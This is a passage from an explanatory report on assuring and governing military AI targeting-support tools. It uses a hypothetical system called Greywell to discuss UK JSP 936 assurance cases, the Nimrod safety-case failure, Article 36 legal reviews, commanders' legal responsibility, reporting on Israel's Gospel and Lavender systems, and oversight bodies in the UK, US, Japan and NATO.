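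The new claim has to state the limit about buildings in the top line, because a busy commander may read only that line and miss a warning further down.

### Uses that nobody can assure

The case of the buildings is an example of what JSP 936 calls "assurance risk", the risk associated with the assurance process itself. It can arise when requirements are imprecise, when a system is too complex to trace, or when its behaviour is unpredictable or changes over time. This differs from the risk that the AI is wrong. Greywell might be right about nearly every building, but the corps has no good reason to rely on it while nobody can check. JSP 936 concludes that in some applications the problem is too great and "AI must not be adopted".

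This rule is unusually firm for a policy that encourages AI, but the directive sets no threshold for applying it. Its cover note says it is much more likely that a concept can be delivered responsibly than that it is inherently unacceptable. A team that wants its tool approved can therefore always promise more testing.

One way to apply the rule is to ask the team what evidence would settle its most serious doubt and when it could have that evidence. For buildings, the team might need three months to visit a random sample of sites, so the corps can postpone that use. If nobody can name a feasible test for Greywell's forecast of whether a neighbouring state will invade, the joint headquarters should refuse to use the forecast, although it could still let Greywell count the brigades near the border.

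The directive accepts that some systems can tolerate incorrect outputs if the overall outcome is still acceptable. The brigade's ranking might qualify, because analysts can check it against their separate drone feed. The corps has no such check against a false record that everyone trusts.

### "No riskier than what it replaces"

JSP 936 also lets a team argue that an AI system is no riskier than the existing technology or human decision it replaces. If people used to plan vehicle routes, for example, the risk of failure should be no higher when AI plans them. This principle is sensible because an army that demands perfection from software while accepting frequent mistakes from tired officers may keep the more dangerous method.

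The argument needs a figure for the old method, and often nobody has one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a pattern for comparing the two methods in such cases on substitutes for correctness, such as consistency. They apply it to a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts, in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two human reviewers who scored each bid. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency was 2.8% for the human-AI pairs and 3.0% for the human pairs. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse.

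They acknowledge that they have no correct scores to compare with, but this limits what the result can support, because two reviewers who make the same mistake are still perfectly consistent. If the corps used this measure, and Greywell and a reviewer both trusted the database, they would agree about every abandoned barracks, and their shared error would make the new process look better.

A command can usually measure its old practice while people who can still do it are available. Before the corps disbands its old targeting cell, it needs to compare reviewers with and without Greywell on files whose answers don't come from the suspect database. If the cell has already gone, the corps should record the baseline as unknown in the case and rely on an absolute limit, such as the limit of 12 wrong nominations a month.

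A measured baseline can still mislead when AI increases the amount of work, because the number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose the old cell sent 20 nominations a day to review, and 1% of them were wrong and got through to the commander. That makes six wrong nominations in 30 days. In the corps's first version of the case, only 0.4% of Greywell's nominations were wrong and got through, but at 100 nominations a day, that made 12 in the same period.

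JSP 936 refers to the "specific risk from the AI" but doesn't settle which of these comparisons counts. A commander might defend the higher total because the corps also destroys more launchers, which may save lives. The farmer would probably care more about the total. An approver should see both figures and the military benefit, and also ask whether the old practice was acceptable.

### The Nimrod precedent

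An assurance case can also fail because the people who write it look only for evidence that supports it. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the independent inquiry into the loss, reported that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

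The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Nimrod Review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one. It did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

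The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to argue that a platform was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He added that complicated diagrams can make an argument seem stronger than it is. A corps could make the "safe anyway" mistake if it treated six months without a known wrongful attack as proof that Greywell was safe, especially if nobody had investigated the strikes.

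Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write them instead of outsourcing them to industry, to keep them short, and to give frontline staff a major role. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming that a system was safe. In a December statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. However, Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it.

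Feakins and colleagues discuss a similar objection to safety cases for AI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing them has bad "epistemic effects" (it makes people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That describes good practice, but doesn't show how often teams achieve it. Habli and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work, and that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible.

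Independent challenge is the more practical remedy. Haddon-Cave, drawing on the York safety researcher Tim Kelly, observed that a case needs people who can write it and people who can attack it, and that the skills to attack it are too often missing. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. Greywell's challengers would need the raw test data, access to the reviewers and patrols, and a direct route to the official who signs the case. Including a soldier who had walked past the empty barracks might help them more than adding another expert in argument diagrams. The challengers' pay and promotion should not depend on whether the case is approved.

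The corps can test its challengers much as it tests its reviewers. Before the real review, it could give them a copy of the case with one serious planted flaw, such as 100 test answers that came from Greywell's own output. If they correct only the wording, the approver should not count their review as evidence.

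## Reviewing legality before and during use

Greywell's assurance case estimates how many wrong nominations will reach the commander, but even an accurate estimate doesn't show that the corps may lawfully use the tool. Military lawyers assess legality at two points. Before a force adopts a new means of fighting, they consider whether anyone could use it lawfully and under what conditions. During operations, they advise commanders on particular attacks.

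### What Article 36 requires, and of whom

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that if every use would be unlawful, the state must keep the weapon off the battlefield, and if only some uses would be unlawful, it must restrict those uses.

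More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties. The US reviews weapons as a matter of policy, but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even without the treaty. Israel said in 2016 that legal reviews are the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means, but it did not accept a duty to conduct them. Israel's practice is less clear, since an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* states that the US, "unlike Israel", has used review procedures.

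States outside the protocol may still have a duty to review, because Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges them to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that a state which fields military AI without assessing whether the AI can comply with that law has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. They extend this duty to tools that aren't weapons and to changes made after fielding. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires reviews but reads it more narrowly, as requiring a check against humanitarian law before a system reaches the battlefield. Article 36, by contrast, applies from the first study and covers all international law that binds the state.

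### The dispute over software that only advises

The treaty doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method". Buchan describes a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks and a method as the general way in which a force uses one, such as high-altitude bombing. A means is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He therefore counts software that processes information for targeting as a means of warfare, even if people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate doesn't meet this definition.

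On this reading, Greywell needs a review for its work at the brigade and the corps. It is harder to say whether its work at the joint headquarters needs one, because comparing courses of action shapes a campaign without selecting a target.

Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, summarise the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska's case for reviewing advisory tools. She proposes four criteria:

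- whether the tool could make it harder for the state to obey humanitarian law
- whether it is integral to military decisions
- whether it provides intelligence that a commander can act on, beyond simply presenting information
- whether its makers intend it to contribute, even indirectly, to harm on the battlefield, and whether it can

The opposing case starts from narrower definitions. The US reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limits weapon systems to components that directly cause injury or damage, which a ranked list on a screen does not. Trabucco and Larsen add the practical objection that a new military system already goes through extensive testing before a force buys it, and this testing could address many of Klonowska's concerns.

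Procurement tests can show that Greywell mislabels at most 2% of civilian vehicles, but not what a commander may lawfully do with a list that contains such errors. Trabucco and Larsen accept that a tool that isn't formally reviewed may get less legal scrutiny, and they suggest adding a tailored legal review to procurement. That would provide most of what Klonowska wants. They still disagree mainly about whether a state may choose to skip that review.

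The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), also by Goussac and Liivoja, favours looking at what a tool does and whether international law regulates that function, which avoids much of the argument about definitions. Reviews would then cover tools used at the joint headquarters, because its casualty estimates affect precautions and the law on the use of force governs advice about starting a war. But much military software touches some legal rule, and lawyers are scarce, so a force could reasonably give a supply forecasting tool a short review and a targeting tool a long one.

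There is little evidence that states already review purely advisory tools, partly because they usually keep reviews secret. No state appears to have published a completed review of such a tool. The Australian Department of Defence requires early legal advice on whether AI "in a weapon system" needs an Article 36 review. Its policy requires all military AI to be lawful but does not explicitly extend this process to advisory tools. An earlier Australian Department of Defence rule (2020) required legal review of any new or materially modified means of warfare, which would include Greywell under Buchan's definition, though the rule may have lapsed in 2023. Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) suggests this as a model for AI. Governments described their review practices to one another in Geneva in March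 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

### What a review of Greywell would examine

Reviewers assess the normal or expected use of a system and need not foresee every possible misuse, so it is important to describe the expected use honestly. If the corps promises 20 minutes per nomination but assigns only enough reviewers to allow two minutes, the expected use is a two-minute review. If staff will predictably copy the brigade's labels straight into a target list, that is also part of the expected use. A lawyer should therefore ask for the user manual and also the duty roster, which shows how many reviewers are available.

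**Evidence of performance** is harder to judge. Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they must understand the test results well enough to question them, and they should ask where the correct answers came from. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. The supplier holds much of the information and may withhold it as a trade secret. Even so, a state that buys a system must do its own review and can't just adopt the opinion of the seller or another government.

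The review also has to consider the human role, including who can refuse a nomination and what that person sees. Buchan gives the example of an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers could approve it with a checklist of conditions for commanders. Greywell's checklist might limit its use to planned attacks on vehicles in temperate farmland and towns, and require 20 minutes of review and an observation of civilians from the last six hours. The corps's own lawyers need that checklist because they lack the time and technical help to repeat the review in the field.

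A **later change** may call for a new review. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, requires one after "significant changes" but not minor ones. Buchan likewise calls for a new review after a material change and rejects continuous review. The UK policy he quotes is stricter, requiring further review after any change in a system's use or capability. The table applies Buchan's approach to Greywell.

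| Change | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| The map loads faster | No, because the tool does the same job |
| Developers retrain the object detector | Yes, if tests show a material change in its errors |
| Buildings return to the target list | Yes, because the first review excluded them |
| The corps uses Greywell for troops under fire | Yes, because reviewers have two minutes instead of 20 |
| Approved nominations go directly to firing units | Yes, because the commander no longer decides on each attack |
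| The state joins a treaty that restricts AI in targeting | Yes, because its legal obligations have changed |

Retraining is difficult to classify because nobody can tell from the size of an update whether its effects are minor. After each update, the corps should send the new test results to the lawyers, who can then decide whether to reopen the review. The Cove recommends that Australia publish such a trigger for reopening reviews of decision-support tools, and cites the Pentagon's 2026 break with Anthropic as a case in which a model's supplier changed while forces were relying on the model.

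Even a good review can't settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses states should ban. Goussac and Liivoja call it a procedural mechanism that applies existing law and leaves new standards to international agreement.

### The reasonable commander

Once a tool is in use, a commander must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack. Courts judge those decisions by what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time. The principle goes back to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated part of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. A tribunal at Nuremberg found that his mistake, given the information he had, did not make the destruction criminal, though it convicted him on other charges.

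In its 2003 Galić judgment, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar standard to proportionality. The judges asked whether someone in the attacker's position, who was reasonably well informed and made sensible use of the available information, could have foreseen that civilian casualties would be excessive.

AI makes it harder to decide what counts as "available information". Suppose Greywell holds a drone image of children near a launcher, but it is the fortieth image in the file and nobody opens it. A commander who had a day to plan would struggle to argue that the image was unavailable. The argument is stronger if the commander had only 90 seconds, unless the commander chose the pace that left so little time.

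### Relying on a recommendation, and ignoring one

Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires into a wood because she hears rustling. Her attack is probably indiscriminate, but the same shot is probably lawful if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from that wood. A label that reads "launcher, 94%" is weak evidence, like the rustling, if the commander knows nothing about how often such labels are right. It is stronger evidence if the tool is working within its reviewed conditions, its confidence scores have matched real results, and a patrol has separately seen the vehicle.

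The law sets no acceptable error rate, and high average accuracy doesn't override a specific reason for doubt. If the vehicle labelled as a launcher is towing pipes across a field at harvest time, the commander must take that into account even if Greywell is right 98% of the time. Additional Protocol I also presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Trabucco and Larsen conclude that commanders must disregard a system whose outputs prove unreliable, even when higher headquarters has ordered them to use it. They recommend giving commanders enough information about training, testing and risk to recognise when a system is unreliable.

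Ignoring a recommendation to attack is rarely a legal problem, because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Ignoring a warning is more likely to be one. If Greywell shows a hospital 300 metres from the target and the commander dismisses the warning without checking, it is hard to argue that the staff took all feasible precautions. The commander may reject the warning for a good reason, such as a patrol's report that the hospital moved last month, but should record that reason.

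A commander might also have to justify switching the tool off. In the invented trial, reviewers accepted fewer harmless vehicles as targets with Greywell than without it. If that difference held up in a larger trial, it would be hard to defend switching Greywell off just to save time. Jamming or signs that the enemy was deceiving the software would be good reasons to switch it off. This would not create a general duty to use AI, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances.

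Trabucco and Larsen expect better technology to raise expectations of certainty. That could make some commanders too cautious and others too trusting.

### What a lawyer can check in one minute

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but it doesn't require a lawyer to approve every attack. One lawyer with seven hours to review targets can spend 21 minutes on each of 20 targets, about four minutes on each of 100, or about one minute on each of 400.

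An article in The Cove describes a faster case. An Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise an attack recommended by an ally's AI, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes a script of five questions, which leaves six seconds for each. The first four cover whether evidence independent of the AI identifies a lawful target, whether the proportionality assessment holds, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules permit the attack regardless of the ally's. The last is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" An answer such as "whether anyone has seen the building this week" gives the commander a reason to wait.

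A lawyer can confirm in about a minute that the approver has the authority, that the rules of engagement allow this type of target, that the location is not on the list of protected sites, and that the file contains a recent casualty estimate. But the legality of the attack may also depend on facts the lawyer can't establish: whether the vehicle is a launcher, whether the list of protected sites is complete, whether the casualty estimate is sound, and how much destroying the target would help.

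Ordinary code can do much of the first kind of checking and block incomplete files. Lawyers could then spend their time on attacks near civilians and on a random sample of the rest. They could also look for patterns that no single file shows, such as 50 approvals with the same written reason. The drawback is that most attacks would go ahead without individual legal advice. Each file should record whether a lawyer has examined it, so that the commander doesn't mistake an automated check for a legal opinion.

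### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza after October 2023 is the best-known test of these rules. An AI system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while another, Lavender, deals with people. Most public information about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, which relied on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove quotes the military's reply.

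| Issue | Abraham's sources | Israeli military | Position on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Marks suspected members of armed groups, including junior ones, as potential targets | It is "a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources | Lavender exists, and analysts use its information in targeting |
| How people check it | Often for about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | The systems aid human analysis and do not replace it | Both accounts include human analysts; nobody outside has verified how long they took |
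| Scale and accuracy | About 37,000 people marked, about 10% of them wrongly | The figures are "baseless in fact" | No independent audit is public |

The accounts of Gospel are also second-hand. Trabucco and Larsen, relying on reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, write that it can produce 200 targets in ten days. A "targeting room" that includes a legal adviser and an intelligence officer then considers each recommendation. NPR also reported that a high-ranking officer must approve a stationary target, and that the chief of staff or deputy must approve targeting an individual. These approval requirements are hard to reconcile with thousands of 20-second checks, unless senior officers approved whole categories of people or the checks were only one stage of the process. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

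If the 20-second account is accurate and nobody made a fuller check, the legal problem is serious. Being male doesn't make someone a combatant, so confirming that a target is male verifies almost nothing about whether he is one. Trabucco and Larsen compare Lavender with three elements of meaningful human control set out by the advocacy group Article 36: adequate information, a positive human action and accountability. They find that a person did act, but that 20 seconds is unlikely to satisfy the purpose of requiring human action. If analysts had already verified each person through other intelligence, a short final check would be much less troubling.

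The military's description of Lavender as a database doesn't determine whether it needs a legal review. Buchan classifies both systems as means of warfare because they help people identify whom and what to attack. Israel isn't bound by Article 36, and it is not publicly known whether the country reviewed either system before using it.

### Why it is hard to convict one person

Suppose an attack on a target Greywell nominated kills the farmer on his tractor. The supplier's training data contained no irrigation equipment. An integrator removed the word "probable" from the map. A reviewer approved the file in two minutes, a lawyer checked only the distance to the nearest hospital, and the commander trusted them all. Each contributed to the death, but perhaps none knew enough to foresee it.

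War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. A court also can't combine several people's small mistakes into one crime. The supplier's engineers are even harder to prosecute, because they did their work years before the attack and a prosecutor would usually have to show that they knew they were assisting a crime.

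This doesn't excuse commanders. Trabucco and Larsen write that an Israeli commander could not escape culpability by blaming Gospel, because people authorise its targets and must verify them. Test results can also affect culpability by informing the commander of a system's risks. A corps commander who has read that reviewers miss half of the planted errors, and who still orders attacks on their approval alone, is closer to recklessness than one who never received such a report. That could tempt commanders to avoid testing, so a force should make it compulsory.

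Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be held responsible for attacks they did not order. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require superiors to act if they know, or have information that should lead them to conclude, that subordinates are committing violations. A general who sees logs of 40-second approvals followed by reports of dead civilians has reason to investigate. But a superior's criminal liability normally depends on a crime by a subordinate, and software doesn't count as a subordinate. If the people under the superior made only honest mistakes, there is no crime for the superior to answer for.

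State responsibility covers more cases because it doesn't require a guilty individual. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation if the case demands it. A state can't avoid this by blaming its supplier, although it may be able to recover money under the contract.

The farmer's family would still have to show that the attack broke the law. An attack based on a reasonable mistake may be lawful, the evidence may be secret, and few courts would hear the claim. The family's position would be better if the state had never reviewed Greywell, because on Goussac and Liivoja's reading of the Geneva Conventions, the state would have breached a duty of its own, regardless of what the commander reasonably believed.

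## Assigning responsibility: officers, boards and annual statements

Any court that examines the attack on the farmer will do so years later and will probably struggle to convict anyone. Someone has to answer for Greywell much earlier, while the corps can still change how it uses the tool. Defence ministries try to assign this responsibility through named posts, boards and regular reports. The UK has published its structure in some detail, but the posts are new. The US built its programme earlier and has since let parts of it run down.

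### From project to minister in the UK

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 adds AI duties to the posts that already govern military software. In the table, "must" means a duty is compulsory and "should" means it is recommended.

| Post or body | Duty |
|---|---|
| Senior responsible owner, the official accountable for a project | Must tell the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer about any medium- or high-risk AI project |
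| Ethics manager | Should coordinate ethics work with the quality and safety managers on large or ethically risky projects |
| Independent ethics assurance | Should exist on the same projects |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | Must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has appropriate assurance |
| The organisation's executive board | Must send the Second Permanent Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance each year, with auditable evidence behind it |
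| Second Permanent Secretary | Receives the statements and approves the uses with the highest risk ratings |
| Ministers | Approve such uses by exception |

This chain of responsibility has some weaknesses. The project's owner has to report "medium or high risk" projects, but the directive's own ratings run from Minor to Critical and include neither "medium" nor "high". An owner will probably treat a Moderate rating as medium, though one who is short of time could read the rule differently. The ethics manager may also hold another post, such as safety manager, if the organisation can demonstrate the person's competence and independence. That is realistic when few people have the skills, but a safety manager who answers to the project's owner has the same reason as everyone else on the project to keep it on schedule.

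Under British rules, when AI passes from one organisation to another, the outgoing Responsible AI Senior Officer must check that the new organisation has people in place to answer for it, and the incoming officer must understand and accept the risk. Greywell might pass from a government laboratory to the procurement agency and then to the Army, with a different senior officer each time. The governance chapter of JSP 936 gives less guidance on what happens when two organisations use the same model at once. If the Army learns that Greywell's object detector confuses irrigation pipes with launchers, the chapter has no specific rule requiring the Army's senior officer to warn the joint headquarters.

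Teams can also depart from the directive where they can't comply with it, provided that they assess and manage the extra risk. Older AI already in use only has to comply as far as possible. Some flexibility is necessary because the ministry can't rebuild every old system. But the directive's requirements provide less assurance than they seem to unless someone publishes how often teams depart from them.

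The AI Ethics Advisory Panel is outside the chain and gives advice but has no role in approvals. The ministry set it up in 2021 with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society, including some critics. The panel helped write the five British principles, commented on draft policy and reviewed real cases. It had met ten times by October 2025, or two or three times a year, which is often enough to improve a policy but not to follow a targeting tool whose list changes every day.

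### What the senior officers do not do

Responsible AI Senior Officers in the UK Ministry of Defence set up processes, training and routes for raising problems, and delegate much of the work to specialists. They do not develop, test or certify AI systems, or direct how units use them in operations. To prevent misunderstanding of the title, the ministry describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical".

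The annual statement therefore describes how the Army manages its AI projects, not how well the systems perform. The Army could truthfully report that all its AI projects have a named owner and a risk rating in the same year that Greywell nominates abandoned barracks as targets.

This design makes sense because one senior officer can't inspect every model in the Army, and the people who run a project know its risks better. The drawback is that after a bad strike, everyone can blame someone else. The senior officer can say the right processes were in place, the project team can say it had approval, and the commander can say the tool was approved.

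The duty to stop a dangerous system shows the problem most clearly. JSP 936 requires a halt when severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent. If a system in operational use behaves outside acceptable bounds, it must be taken out of use until a review "at the appropriate level", but the clause doesn't name the person who does this. A peacetime project team can settle that at a meeting, but an unassigned duty will probably go undone at two in the morning, with 100 nominations waiting and a general asking about launchers. The corps should name a post in that clause before it deploys.

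### The ministry's report on its own officers

The October 2025 report summarises the first round of annual statements. By then 17 organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the state-owned steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, had nominated a senior officer. The UK Ministry of Defence judged its work on responsible AI to be at a "formative stage".

The organisations' maturity in using AI varied widely. Most had included AI in their strategies, and some had rewritten the central assurance framework to suit their own work. A minority were not yet using AI. The work of turning policy into guidance for particular uses, including complex and high-risk ones, was unfinished.

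Skills were a problem among leaders and ordinary staff as well as specialists. More than half of the 17 organisations had introduced training or guidance on AI ethics, so as many as eight may not have. The statements also included requests for more training for senior leaders, who have to recognise poor products as well as promising ones.

Support for the senior officers was mostly improvised, with technical experts helping them on top of their main jobs. This worked for a few projects, but the ministry accepts that it won't be enough as the number of AI uses grows, and that the larger organisations would benefit from dedicated teams.

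The ministry wrote this summary about itself, and some of it is hard to check. The ministry concludes that its governance matches its level of AI activity, but gives no count of systems, refused approvals or halted projects. In the last paragraph it urges action on "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list them. The admissions about skills and support are the most credible part, because the ministry had little to gain by exaggerating them.

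The statements are annual, so a second round should exist by now, but the ministry appears not to have published a report on it by early December 2026.

### What outsiders can see

British critics complain mostly about a lack of information. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, points to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. A second article, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), adds that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, quoted by Computer Weekly, called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group was criticising weapons policy, but the ministry relies on the same idea of human involvement for software that only advises.

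Drawing on a freedom of information request, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November that the ministry has no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. This example concerns policy papers rather than targeting files, and JSP 936 doesn't cover low-risk office software. For AI within its scope, though, the directive requires every document or image to state that AI helped to produce it. An organisation could count its uses of AI by collecting those labels. Without such a count, a senior officer can't tell whether the annual statement has left any out.

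Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, want mandatory testing and transparency about how the ministry puts its policy into practice. They note that the UK plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. The directive already requires teams to demonstrate performance, so repeating that requirement in a new rule would add little. The rule would add more if it let Parliament or a regulator see the results and exemptions.

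### The American programme

The Pentagon's AI office writes guidance, and the armed services and agencies carry it out, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A 2021 memorandum set six priorities for responsible AI, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks. One of the first tasks the department completed was having each service and agency name a lead official for responsible AI.

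Much of the rest has gone slowly. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, reports that 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The working council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, so GAO thinks it could lapse again.

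The central team is also small. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the department authorised ten posts for responsible AI in 2023, including an ethicist, and that only three were filled in February 2026. AI office staff said they were unlikely to fill the others while the office restructured after its move under the research and engineering chief. The office's head used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but an objection to a popular project must now first pass through an official whose job is to develop technology. The office's renaming in November makes the future of the vacant posts harder to predict.

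Department officials told GAO that the council's lapse was due to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The department has accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which are to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing gap.

GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny reports that nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases respondents said no requirement for the system matched the department's responsible AI priorities, and that three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. The department counted 378 AI uses in February, so these ten can't represent them all, but they show that a service can have an oversight body and still field a system without specific requirements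 for that body to check.

In one answer, the Marine Corps said the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where most targeting work takes place.

### The weapons directive and advisory software

Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on military AI, covers less than people often assume. The directive, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

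The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not normally cover Greywell's list of nominations. That could change if engineers built the same ranking into a missile launcher's fire control, because the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it points out or prioritises targets and a person selects which to attack. The directive's rules on testing and design would then apply, although the senior review generally would not.

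An American corps could use Greywell to nominate 100 targets a day without the approval that a single new autonomous drone might need. Human approval of each attack is a reasonable basis for a lighter process, but reviewers who miss a fifth of the errors give less protection than the distinction between Greywell and autonomous drones implies.

### Fewer testers and a board to remove barriers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because the services were evaluating their own weapons. The office oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46. He said a review had found redundant work that no statute required, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

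The services still have their own test agencies, so the cut did not end operational testing. Defenders of the cut can argue that a second layer of testers slows software that changes every month. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and doubted that the remaining staff could oversee critical programmes. His objection is stronger for AI than for a truck because few people can judge whether a test set came from a faulty database. A service's own testers also work for the organisation that wants the product. The Pentagon also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians.

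The January 2026 AI strategy goes further, calling for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect AI, and favours models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military use. A Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute.

The department has serious reasons to want AI quickly. Rivals are investing heavily, and approval rules, many of them written for hardware that stays the same for decades, can hold up useful software for months. People may die if a launcher fires while the corps waits for a better tool. Part of GAO's answer also concerns speed. People adopt AI quickly when they have confidence in it, and the responsible AI programme was meant to provide that confidence. A commander who has seen Greywell nominate an empty barracks may stop using it.

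The board's power is broad because many of the safeguards are the department's own policy, including the ethical principles, the responsible AI toolkit and Directive 3000.09. The laws of war and the reports that Congress requires fall outside that policy. The department appears not to have published a list of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the board mostly removes duplicate paperwork or tests that would have found problems. The British directive also lets teams depart from its requirements, but ties each departure to a risk assessment.

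Congress, by contrast, has added some requirements. The defense authorisation act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. An earlier act requires the department to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI staffing and coordination. Putting them into law would also prevent the board from waiving them, which matters more now than it did a year ago.

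### Japan's review and NATO's board

Japan requires review at an earlier stage. In June 2025 its defence ministry published guidelines for the research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials classify projects as high or low risk according to how the AI's output affects the use of destructive force. A high-risk project must pass both a legal and policy review and a technical review before development. The ministry will not develop a fully autonomous lethal weapon or equipment that could not comply with international law.

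This gives officials a clearer power to refuse than the British halting clause does, at the stage when refusing is least disruptive. But as their title indicates, the guidelines cover only research and development. They give nobody a role when a headquarters starts using a finished tool for something new, which is how Greywell's use moved from planned attacks to troops under fire.

NATO has a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose main project is a certification standard for responsible AI. The alliance hoped to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but JSP 936 still described it as in development in November 2024. A shared certificate would spare allies from repeating one another's checks, but it could not show that a particular corps gives its reviewers 20 minutes.

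### An officer in the unit

All of these posts are far from the person looking at the yellow box. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) proposes closing that distance by appointing responsible AI officers in military units, much as units already have safety officers. The UK Ministry of Defence endorses the idea and describes working-level officers who pass on new guidance, teach colleagues about AI, report incidents and reduce risks, with a clear route to the senior officer above them. It says early examples have shown this to be "a model for success", but gives no results from them.

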